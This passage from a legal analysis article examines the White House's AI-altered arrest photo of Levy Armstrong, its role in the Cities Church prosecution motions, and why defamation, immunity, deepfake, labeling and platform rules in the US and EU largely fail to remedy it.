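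As evidence, the joke has the same weakness as the altered image. It appeared after the grand jury had indicted Lemon, and White House staff wrote it. The motion therefore uses it to support a much longer record. Trump had been insulting Lemon online since at least 2017, and called him a "loser" and "lightweight" on the day prosecutors sought an arrest warrant. Bondi promised to pursue those who took part and added, "I don't care if you're a failed CNN journalist". Harmeet Dhillon, whose division was handling the case, warned Lemon within hours of the protest, "You are on notice!"

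Bondi's and Dhillon's remarks are better evidence than either White House post. They ran the department that brought the charges, they spoke before the indictment, and they referred to Lemon's journalism, which is the protected activity he says the government is punishing. A pun on Lemon's name shows only that someone at the White House was enjoying the arrest. Prosecutors can answer that Bondi was denying journalists a special exemption, not threatening them for reporting, but the remarks still give a judge something to interpret.

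Levy Armstrong has less evidence of this kind. Trump condemned the protesters as a group, and she was a local figure before January, whereas he had been attacking Lemon for a decade. But the White House added tears to her image, which suggests that officials wanted the arrest to look more humiliating than it was. That makes the altered image somewhat better evidence of malice than the post about Lemon, which mocked a true event and may have been mere gloating. The image still doesn't connect that malice to the people who decided to charge her.

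In his motion, Lemon also objects to how the government investigated. In February, Magistrate Judge John Docherty refused a warrant for information about subscribers to Lemon's YouTube channel because the information could not help prove a crime. Investigators then sought similar information for ten YouTube accounts with a summons under a customs law, which did not require a judge's approval. The accounts included those of Fort and the conservative broadcaster Megyn Kelly. The government defended its use of customs powers by describing the protest as "an attempted assault on a federal officer".

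Fort's motion argues more broadly that the case is part of a pattern of retaliation. It quotes a June ruling in another case, in which Chief Judge Patrick Schiltz referred to a "well-established history" of the government using criminal law against Trump's adversaries. If judges accept this argument, they may be less inclined to assume that prosecutors acted properly, and would give more weight to a post such as the altered image.

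### Doubts about the government's pictures

At a trial, the image might be most useful to the defence in cross-examination. Before a jury can see a photograph or video, the side presenting it must offer enough evidence that it is what they say it is. This standard is low, and a witness who was there can usually meet it. Defence lawyers could remind the jury that the government had already published a false picture of one defendant and ask why anyone should trust its other photographs and videos.

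Prosecutors would have a good answer, because much of their evidence comes from livestreams that people at the protest made and published themselves. The White House's communications staff had no role in making them, and the defendants have copies to compare with the prosecution's. A judge might also keep the altered image from the jury if it seemed likely to distract them from what happened in the church.

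The admitted falsehood about Fort helps the defense more than the altered image does, because an agent working on the case stated it under oath, about what genuine footage showed. Jurors can see the problem without suspecting forged video, as long as they notice that the government's written descriptions don't always match the recordings and then watch the recordings closely.

### The motions before the court

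The defendants filed most of their joint challenges on 31 August. Their central complaint, according to MPR News' *Cities Church defendants file dozens of motions challenging charges* (2026), is that the Trump administration targeted them unfairly. The table lists the main joint motions and the dates of the government's replies, as given by NACDL.

| Ground for dismissal | Argument | Filed | Government's opposition |
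|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to state an offence | The alleged acts don't meet the legal definition of either crime | 24 June | 16 October |
| Vindictive and selective prosecution | The government is punishing the defendants' views | 31 August | 16 October |
| Outrageous misconduct | The government's behaviour violates due process | 31 August | 12 October |
| Illegal summonses | Investigators misused their powers to get records | 31 August | 18 September |
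| First Amendment | The Constitution protects the protest | 31 August | 16 October |
| Commerce Clause | Congress had no power to pass the FACE Act's worship provision | 31 August | 15 October |

The titles don't show whether the motions on vindictiveness and misconduct cite the altered image, or whether the government defends it in its replies. The image would most naturally come up in those two motions. The early request about release conditions is still the only filing in the case publicly known to have relied on it.

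The defendants, who face two felony charges with a combined maximum of 20 years, may have a better chance with an argument that doesn't need the image. *Joint Motion to Dismiss Counts One and Two*, which 33 of them joined, argues that the indictment describes no crime even if every allegation in it is true. A judge could grant the motion without deciding what motivated anyone in Washington, which makes it an easier way to end the case than a finding of vindictiveness. Lawfare had concluded soon after the first indictment that the charges were vulnerable to dismissal before trial on several grounds.

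Hearings on more than five dozen motions began on 3 November. MPR News' *Cities Church defendants head to court to challenge charges* (2026) reports that the indictment treats chants such as "This is what community looks like" as threatening. Outside the courthouse after the first hearing, Levy Armstrong called the charges "a clear targeted attack" and accused the prosecutors of lacking integrity. The government had earlier complained that the defendants were trying to "micromanage" its prosecution. Hoggard's *Journalists Don Lemon, Georgia Fort seek dismissal in St. Paul church protest* (2026) reports that on 9 November Lemon and Fort were among those asking the court to dismiss the case.

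The next day, Levy Armstrong filed a supplement about a quotation in the indictment, which accuses her of telling Jonathan Parnell, the pastor leading the service, "The time for judgment has come". Prosecutors present this as a threat. According to Burris in *Prosecution of church protesters hits snag over anti-Christian allegations*, Parnell told the grand jury that he remembered her saying "judgment begins in the House of God" and recognised it as a verse from the First Letter of Peter. Levy Armstrong denies saying it. Her lawyer wrote that none of the recordings contains the remark, but accepted that a jury might have to settle the point.

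Burris does not mention the altered image in connection with this filing, which is about the government's words. If Parnell's testimony is accurate, the indictment turned a Bible verse into something closer to a threat. That complaint is more relevant to the case than one about the picture could be, because it concerns what Levy Armstrong did in the church.

NACDL lists no ruling on the joint motions and no trial date, though its latest entry is from 16 October. In their motions, Lemon and Fort ask for a hearing on the government's motives if Judge Provinzino won't dismiss the charges. A hearing could matter more than a dismissal for the altered image, because if the judge allowed Levy Armstrong's lawyers to seek the White House's messages about the arrest, they might learn who ordered the tears added, which software was used and whether anyone in the Justice Department knew. The White House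 would almost certainly fight such a request, and a judge could reasonably limit the inquiry to the prosecutors.

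## Which rules bind a government that posts an altered photograph

Federal law almost completely protects the government from defamation lawsuits, the obvious remedy outside the criminal case for a false and humiliating picture. That protection applies even though Levy Armstrong could probably prove much of what a defamation claim requires. Her lawyer, Jordan Kushner, called the altered image "outrageous defamation" on the day it appeared.

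### Defamation and false light

Defamation is a false statement of fact, published to others, that damages someone's reputation. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, discussed these elements in Gizmodo's *Can You Sue the White House Over an AI Deepfake?* People normally treat a photograph as a factual statement about what it shows, and Goldman thought a fictionalised photo presented as true was exactly what defamation law should cover. He expected the government to reply that the picture was a parody, or so obviously false that nobody took it as fact. He called that argument "sophistry" but thought it could succeed.

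The parody defence looks weaker than Goldman feared, because it depends on what a reasonable viewer would have understood, and nothing in the post itself suggested a joke.

Damage to reputation is harder to prove. Goldman pointed out that people often cry during an arrest and that nobody thinks much less of them for it. Levy Armstrong could answer that a protest leader's reputation depends on composure more than most people's does, but a court might still find the picture insulting rather than defamatory.

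The tears added to the photograph are plainly false, but they may not be damaging enough for a defamation claim. The caption accuses her of organising riots, which is a crime, and courts readily treat such accusations as damaging. But the caption is easier to defend, because the law forgives errors of detail if the gist of a statement is true, and agents had arrested her for organising a disruption in a church.

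Levy Armstrong is probably a public figure, at least on the subject of her own protests, so she would also have to prove "actual malice". Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), this means that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Gizmodo includes an intent to harm someone's reputation in its description of actual malice, but the Supreme Court's test doesn't require it. Whoever added the tears knew that the original photograph didn't show her crying. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the court held that deliberately altering a quotation can meet the test if it materially changes the meaning, and making a calm woman appear to sob seems a fair visual equivalent.

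A false light claim would suit the picture better. It covers publicity that portrays someone falsely in a way a reasonable person would find highly offensive, and it doesn't require damage to reputation. But Minnesota's Supreme Court declined to recognise false light in *Lake v. Wal-Mart Stores* (1998), partly because it feared the effect on free speech. Washington, D.C., recognises it, but Levy Armstrong would have to persuade a court to apply the law of D.C., where the White House works, instead of the law of Minnesota, where she lives.

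### The government's immunity

These arguments might never reach a jury. Under the doctrine of sovereign immunity, nobody can sue the federal government without its consent. *The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)* (Contino and Kuersten, 2023) explains that for much of American history, this kept people injured by federal employees from suing the government. Congress passed the Act in 1946, consenting to many such claims and making the United States liable roughly as a private person would be.

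When Congress allowed people to sue the federal government for damages, it excluded claims for libel and slander. LSU Law Center's *Defamation* gives the example of a health inspector who tells the press about a restaurant's violations. The restaurant generally can't recover damages from the inspector, even if the statements are false. Protecting inspectors makes sense because they have to warn the public quickly and will sometimes make honest mistakes. That is a poor reason to protect someone who adds fake tears to a photograph, but the exclusion makes no exception for deliberate lies. Calling the claim "false light" would probably not avoid the exclusion, because it covers any claim "arising out of" libel and courts look at the substance of a claim.

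The Act treats physical mistreatment differently. According to vLex's *Federal Tort Claims Act*, it excludes claims for assault, battery, false arrest and malicious prosecution, but since 1974 it has made an exception for the acts of federal law enforcement officers. Satara Strong-Allen, whom an agent tackled by mistake at the hotel, may therefore be able to claim compensation for her concussion. Levy Armstrong can't use the exception for the picture, because it doesn't cover libel and White House communications staff aren't law enforcement officers.

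Levy Armstrong could try suing the staff personally. Under the Westfall Act of 1988, the Attorney General can then certify that they were doing their jobs. If the certification stands, the United States replaces them as the defendant, and the case ends because the law that allows such suits against the government excludes libel.

Ten students from Covington Catholic High School in Kentucky sued Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Debra Haaland over tweets about a confrontation on the National Mall in January 2019. Haaland had accused the students of a "display of blatant hate, disrespect, and intolerance". According to Justia's summary of the appeal, *Does v. Haaland* (2020), the Sixth Circuit agreed that members of Congress routinely broadcast their views on current events as part of their work, and it upheld the dismissal of both politicians from the suit. The court did not have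 to decide whether the tweets were true.

A judge has also replaced Trump with the United States as the defendant to some of the claims in *Black Lives Matter D.C. v. United States of America*. That case, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, arose from the response to protests in Lafayette Square on 1 June 2020.

The best-known counterexample is the writer E. Jean Carroll's defamation suit against Trump. The Volokh Conspiracy predicted that a successful substitution would promptly end that case. The substitution never took effect, and in 2024 a jury awarded Carroll $83.3 million. But Carroll sued over Trump's response to her accusation that he had sexually assaulted her long before he took office, so there was a serious argument that the response was personal. Publishing pictures on the White House account is part of the digital staff's job. Levy Armstrong might succeed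 if someone made the altered image privately, for reasons unrelated to work, but nothing suggests that happened.

### Damages for a constitutional violation

A federal statute, section 1983, lets people sue state and local officials for violating their constitutional rights. Congress has never passed an equivalent for federal officials. In *Bivens* (1971) the Supreme Court allowed damages against federal agents over an unlawful search and arrest. It extended that ruling to other claims in 1979 and 1980 but has refused every extension since. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) it ruled out such suits for retaliation against free speech, the claim that would best fit Levy Armstrong's case.

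Even if Levy Armstrong had a right to sue, she would still have to show a constitutional violation. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), police in Kentucky had given shops a flyer of "active shoplifters" that included a man's photograph, although no court had convicted him. The Supreme Court held that damage to reputation alone doesn't violate due process. Judges now require "stigma plus", meaning that the official also took away something tangible, such as a job or a legal right. The State Bar of Michigan's *Pichiorri v. Burghes* (2026) summarises a case about this test, in which a researcher's claims against Ohio State University and its officials failed in December 2025. Levy Armstrong did lose her liberty for a night, but not because of the image.

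Some legislators want to make federal officers easier to sue. Reason's *Bill Introduced in Congress To Codify the First Amendment Right To Film* (2026) describes the Right to Record Act, which would let people sue over interference with filming federal officers. Reason calls suing an individual officer over a constitutional violation "next-to-impossible." The Connecticut General Assembly (2026) considered a bill that would allow suits against federal officers over any constitutional right, but only by Connecticut citizens and people within the state's jurisdiction. The Right to Record Act could protect people who film arrests, as Marques Armstrong did, but neither bill would make posting a false picture unconstitutional.

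Levy Armstrong does not appear to have sued over the image. She has until January 2028 to file an administrative claim, which she must do before suing under the Tort Claims Act. Agencies don't normally publish such claims, so she could have filed one without the public knowing. The Star Tribune reported in February that a civil lawsuit over the disrupted service names her as a defendant, along with Don Lemon, Georgia Fort and others who took part.

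### Rules on publicity, information and spending

A Justice Department regulation could have prevented the release of even the original photograph. The regulation, 28 CFR 50.2, dates from the 1960s and 1970s and tells department staff not to release photographs of a defendant unless this serves a law enforcement purpose, such as finding a fugitive. Levy Armstrong was already in handcuffs, so nobody needed the photograph to find her. By her account, the agent who filmed her was from the FBI, which is part of the department. If the FBI supplied the picture for publicity, it may have broken the rule even before the picture was altered to show her crying.

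But the regulation doesn't cover Homeland Security or White House staff. Professional conduct rules require prosecutors to take reasonable care over what investigators and others assisting them say in public, but a U.S. attorney in Minneapolis doesn't supervise the White House's digital team. Violations usually lead to internal discipline or a complaint to the bar, though a judge might also act within the criminal case.

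The Information Quality Act, a short law from 2000, requires federal agencies to ensure the "quality, objectivity, utility, and integrity" of the information they publish, and to let people ask for corrections. Levy Armstrong's request would be simple, since the correct picture already exists. But the budget office's guidelines under the law exempt press releases, and they probably don't bind the president's immediate staff. In *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006), a federal appeals court also held that the Act gives nobody a court-enforceable right to have information corrected.

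Congress also bans spending on "publicity or propaganda" that it hasn't authorised. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, applies this ban to self-promotion by officials, purely partisan material and covert propaganda. In 2015 it found that the Environmental Protection Agency had broken the ban by getting supporters to spread a message on social media that didn't identify the agency as its source. The GAO's test for covert propaganda is whether the source is concealed. The White House posted the altered image under its own name, so the post wasn't covert in that sense, even though it concealed the alteration.

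A complaint that the post was purely partisan would also be hard to win. "Far-left agitator" is a partisan label, but the GAO gives agencies a lot of leeway when a message is connected to the government's work, as the announcement of a federal arrest is. If the GAO found a violation, it could tell Congress that the spending was illegal but couldn't order the White House to delete the post. The sum would probably be tiny, perhaps half an hour of one employee's salary.

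Records law applies more clearly. The Presidential Records Act of 1978 requires the White House to preserve material that its staff create in their official work. That should include the post, earlier drafts and messages about the picture, and arguably the instruction given to the AI editor. The Act doesn't require any of this material to be accurate. The public can start requesting these records five years after Trump leaves office, which will be January 2034 if he serves out his term. He can keep confidential advice closed for several more years.

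A journalist could get part of the answer sooner from Homeland Security, because the Freedom of Information Act covers the department but not the president's closest staff. The department's emails with the White House on the morning of 22 January might show when one sent the other the photograph. The department could withhold those emails during the prosecution if releasing them would interfere with the case.

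Federal guidance on AI adds little. In 2023 President Biden ordered the White House budget office to write rules on labelling and authenticating the AI content that agencies publish. Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, before the rules existed. The budget office's memorandum of April 2025, which led to Homeland Security's AI inventory, reserves its strictest safeguards for "high-impact" AI, mainly systems whose output is the principal basis for decisions that affect people's rights or safety. A publicity picture isn't the basis for such decisions, and the memorandum doesn't require a label on it.

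### Why deepfake laws miss the picture

American legislators have mostly written deepfake laws about sex and elections, as MultiState, a company that tracks legislation, observes. The altered image concerns neither.

The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed in 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. Since 19 May 2026 it has also required platforms to have a process for removing such images, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law*. Minnesota has also prohibited online services from offering tools that make convincing fake nudes. Levy Armstrong was fully dressed in the altered image, so she couldn't use either law to have it removed.

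Minnesota also restricts political deepfakes. Fortune (2023) described the restrictions, when the state Senate voted for them in May 2023, as covering people who share deepfakes to hurt a candidate or influence an election. FOX 9's *AI campaign text sparks deepfake law questions in Minnesota* (2026) reports that the ban applies within 90 days of a party's nominating convention and during later voting periods. Levy Armstrong wasn't running for office in January. If the law had existed when she ran for mayor in 2017, and the White House had posted a fake of her during that campaign, she could have argued that the law applied. A state prosecutor would still have had to overcome the immunity that federal officials often have from state charges over their official work.

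Other states have similar gaps. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* counts 31 states with laws on AI election content, most of which require disclaimers only in the 90 days before an election. A 2026 Vermont law requires a notice that the material "depicts speech or conduct that did not occur", according to State and Federal Communications (2026). That wording would fit the tears in the altered photograph, but the Vermont law also applies only to elections.

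Widening these laws to cover all political pictures would be legally risky. Courts have blocked election deepfake laws in California and Hawaii on free speech grounds. R Street Institute's *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* notes that most legislators now prefer disclosure to bans, but that disclosure rules might not survive a challenge either. In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino, who now has the church case, rejected a request from a maker of political parodies and a Republican legislator to suspend Minnesota's law. She cited problems with their standing and timing, and did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

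### What the EU would require

Unlike American law, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake, including public authorities, to disclose that the content is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered content that resembles real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The disclosure must be clear and made by the time a person first sees the content.

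A member state's interior ministry that posted such an arrest picture would therefore have to label it in the post. The Act exempts uses that the law authorises for investigating or prosecuting crime, but mocking a suspect online would be hard to fit within that exemption. Dorr's defence wouldn't remove the duty either, because the Act requires disclosure even for evidently satirical work, though it allows a less intrusive form that doesn't spoil the joke.

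The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, although the EU postponed other parts of the Act that summer. National regulators enforce it and can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides whether, and how heavily, to fine its own public bodies. If a government exempted itself from fines, it would still face an order to comply and some public embarrassment.

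The Act does not help Levy Armstrong, because the White House posted the image six months before the labeling duty began. The Act can reach users outside the EU when people inside it use the AI's output, but a European regulator would have almost no practical way to make the White House label an image.

### The bills in Congress

The closest American proposal is the REAL Act, which Bill Foster, a Democrat, and Pete Sessions, a Republican, introduced on 10 December 2025, six weeks before the altered image appeared. *Foster, Sessions Introduce Bipartisan Bill Requiring Government Agencies to Label Content* (Office of Rep. Foster, 2025) presents the bill as a way to let Americans trust what comes through official channels.

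As written, the U.S. House bill *Responsible and Ethical AI Labeling Act* (2025) would cover the White House's post. It applies to the president, the vice president and the staff of federal agencies, and it counts the Executive Office of the President as an agency. Each AI-made or AI-altered item would need a prominent notice in plain language saying that AI was used, how it changed the content and what technology did it. The notice on this image would have to say that someone had used a named program to make a calm woman appear to cry, and the staff would probably not have posted it with that text.

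The bill exempts text overlays, cropping and brightness changes that don't materially alter the meaning, so the caption alone wouldn't need a notice. It exempts content on a personal account only if that content is unrelated to official duties, so Trump couldn't avoid the rule by posting a false picture of a state visit on Truth Social.

If the president, an agency head or the Comptroller General, who runs the GAO, found a violation, the bill would require the administration to retract the content as far as possible, explain how the post came about and, if appropriate, send a corrected version to the same audience. That would be a better remedy than a Community Note because the correction would come from the White House. But the people who published the picture also have the most power to enforce the rule. The bill provides for audits, corrective plans and possible discipline, but no fines,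 and it gives the person in the picture no right to sue. It covers only generative AI, so it would not apply to tears that a retoucher had painted by hand, and an inspector would first have to establish which software the White House had used.

Steptoe (2026), a law firm that tracks AI legislation, still listed the bill in June. No bill introduced since January 2026 appears to impose a similar duty on federal accounts, although several come near it:

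- The AI Labeling Act would require visible and machine-readable labels on AI content, with duties for developers and large platforms, according to the Office of Sen. Warner (2026). The White House's editor might then have labelled the image automatically, unless the staff cropped the label out.
- The Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act, which House members reintroduced in April, would let the Federal Trade Commission take action against companies that leave out machine-readable disclosures, S&P Global (2026) reports. It is aimed at business.
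- The U.S. Senate's *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would bar certain AI models from federal use. Limiting which models staff can use is different from making them label what they publish.
- Utah's HB 276 would direct the state government to adopt verification standards for official websites where misleading media could harm the public, according to the Better Utah Institute. It couldn't bind Washington.

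The NO FAKES Act is the bill furthest along. It cleared the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously on 23 June, according to Piracy Monitor, and would prohibit distributing AI replicas of people without their permission. It covers images in which a person really appeared but someone has "materially altered" the fundamental character of the appearance, which describes fairly well what happened to Levy Armstrong's face. But the bill was a response to worries about cloned singers and actors, and a right to control one's likeness is of little use against the federal government unless Congress clearly waives the government's immunity.

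Members of Congress can also object to such images. In April, Representative Al Green introduced a resolution condemning Trump's AI picture of himself with Christian imagery. The resolution would create no legal obligations (Congress.wiki, 2026).

### X and the news agencies

X could have acted against the post on the first day without going to court. Its rules prohibit deceptively altered media likely to cause serious harm or widespread confusion on public issues, and they allow the company to label or remove such media. Memes and satire are exempt unless they cause significant confusion about their authenticity. On a fair reading, the altered image broke the rules because it was a believable fake of a public event, but X left it up.

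The company treated the White House differently in March 2020, when it put its first "manipulated media" label on a misleadingly edited video of Joe Biden that Dan Scavino, the White House social media director, had posted. Whether a platform applies its rule to official accounts therefore depends largely on its owner, and no outsider can make X do so.

News agencies often distribute photographs supplied by governments, known as handouts, but their standards prohibit adding or removing elements. The National Press Photographers Association applied the same principle to official channels when it condemned the altered image. Misleading changes "violate the basic ethical standards of our profession", it said in a statement quoted in Melcher System's *When Governments Lie With Pixels*. The association can't discipline White House staff, but a news agency can penalize them by refusing their pictures.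 The Christian Science Monitor's *US Army photoshops* describes an early case from 2008. The table also includes two later cases and the altered image.

| Publisher | What it changed | Explanation | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Army, 2008 | Put a dead soldier's head and name on another soldier's photograph | It had no picture for his memorial service and hadn't meant to publish this one | The Associated Press withdrew the picture |
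| US National Archives, 2020 | Blurred Trump's name and words for female anatomy on signs at the 2017 Women's March | It wanted to stay out of current politics | The Archives apologised and removed the display |
| Kensington Palace, 2024 | Made small edits to a family portrait, leaving a child's sleeve misaligned | The Princess of Wales had been experimenting with editing | Agencies withdrew the portrait, and she apologised the next day |
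| White House, 2026 | Added tears to an arrest photograph | "The memes will continue" | The image stayed up |

The royal portrait was the least serious of the four. Nobody showed that the edits misrepresented anything important, but the Associated Press, Reuters, AFP and Getty Images all told their clients to stop using it. AFP's global news director, Phil Chetwynd, said the palace was no longer a trusted source. The princess had been out of public view after surgery, so interest in the portrait was intense and the palace badly needed people to believe its pictures.

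This sanction is a weaker threat to the White House. The agencies' clients had seen the altered image on X within minutes, so there was no handout to recall. An agency could still refuse or specially label all White House handouts, as the Associated Press did for a time with Defense Department photographs after a second doctored picture in 2008. That would have the most effect when photographers have no access and a handout is the only picture.

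The National Archives is the closer comparison in American law. It altered a real photograph of a protest, though only for a promotional display and not in its permanent records. It first defended the blurring, then apologised within about a day of the Washington Post's report and promised to review its procedures. No court or regulator forced it to. It apologised because its purpose is to keep an accurate record, and visitors who doubted its photographs would have little reason to come. Dorr's team measures success in views, so the same criticism gave it no comparable reason to apologise.

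### Whether new rules are needed

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) condemned the altered image but didn't ask for a new law. In a post that Techdirt reprinted in full as *Beware*, the EFF says it has long urged caution about regulating tools that can create false images, and prefers to rely on existing rules for harmful falsehoods. It argues that because the government itself was spreading the falsehood, the government "can and should put an end to this practice on its own". The EFF adds that a reputable news organisation would fire an employee for such an edit, and asks whether the administration might alter military or intelligence images to create a pretext for war.

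The EFF relies on independent evidence to protect against official lies, so it wants the law to protect the right to record law enforcement. Events at the hotel support this part of its argument, because Marques Armstrong's video did more to correct the record than any statute. The argument for relying on existing rules is less convincing. Those rules work against a newspaper or a private troll, but Congress has exempted the government from libel law, the most relevant of them. Telling an administration to stop voluntarily is also a weak remedy when it has promised to continue.

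*When AI-Altered Media Becomes a Due Process Crisis* (Stewart, 2026) draws the opposite conclusion. Nicholas Stewart, who runs a criminal justice reform group, argues that it is unrealistic to expect an administration to restrain itself when it treats control of the story as an asset and faces no penalty for distorting it. He would ban agencies from publishing materially altered arrest pictures without a prominent disclosure, and require them to get a legal review before any edit and preserve the originals for the defence. He also wants agencies to disclose when AI has contributed to their incident reports.

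Stewart fears that such pictures could influence charging decisions, bail and jurors. This picture did not obviously affect charging or bail, but preserving the original takes little effort and is a sensible precaution whether or not Stewart is right. A legal review might also have stopped the picture, if the reviewer was willing to say no to the White House.

Opponents of new rules also have serious arguments. Elected governments have to be able to persuade, and courts accept that officials may promote their own views without giving equal time to the other side. A rule against "misleading" official pictures would require someone to decide which political messages mislead, and whoever decided could apply the rule selectively. If the rule also covered the public, it would threaten satirists, who were among those challenging the laws in Hawaii, California and Minnesota. A president might also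 object that Congress has no authority to edit the White House's speech, a question the courts haven't settled.

Most of these objections are weaker against a disclosure rule that covers only official accounts. Private satirists could still publish what they like, and the government could still post jokes if it labelled them. Congress already attaches conditions to the money that pays for official publicity. Enforcement is the harder problem. Goldman told Gizmodo that voters were traditionally expected to punish politicians who publish falsehoods, and that this model had "clearly broken down". Unless someone outside the White House had the power to order a correction, staff could ignore a disclosure law as safely as they ignored the Community Note.
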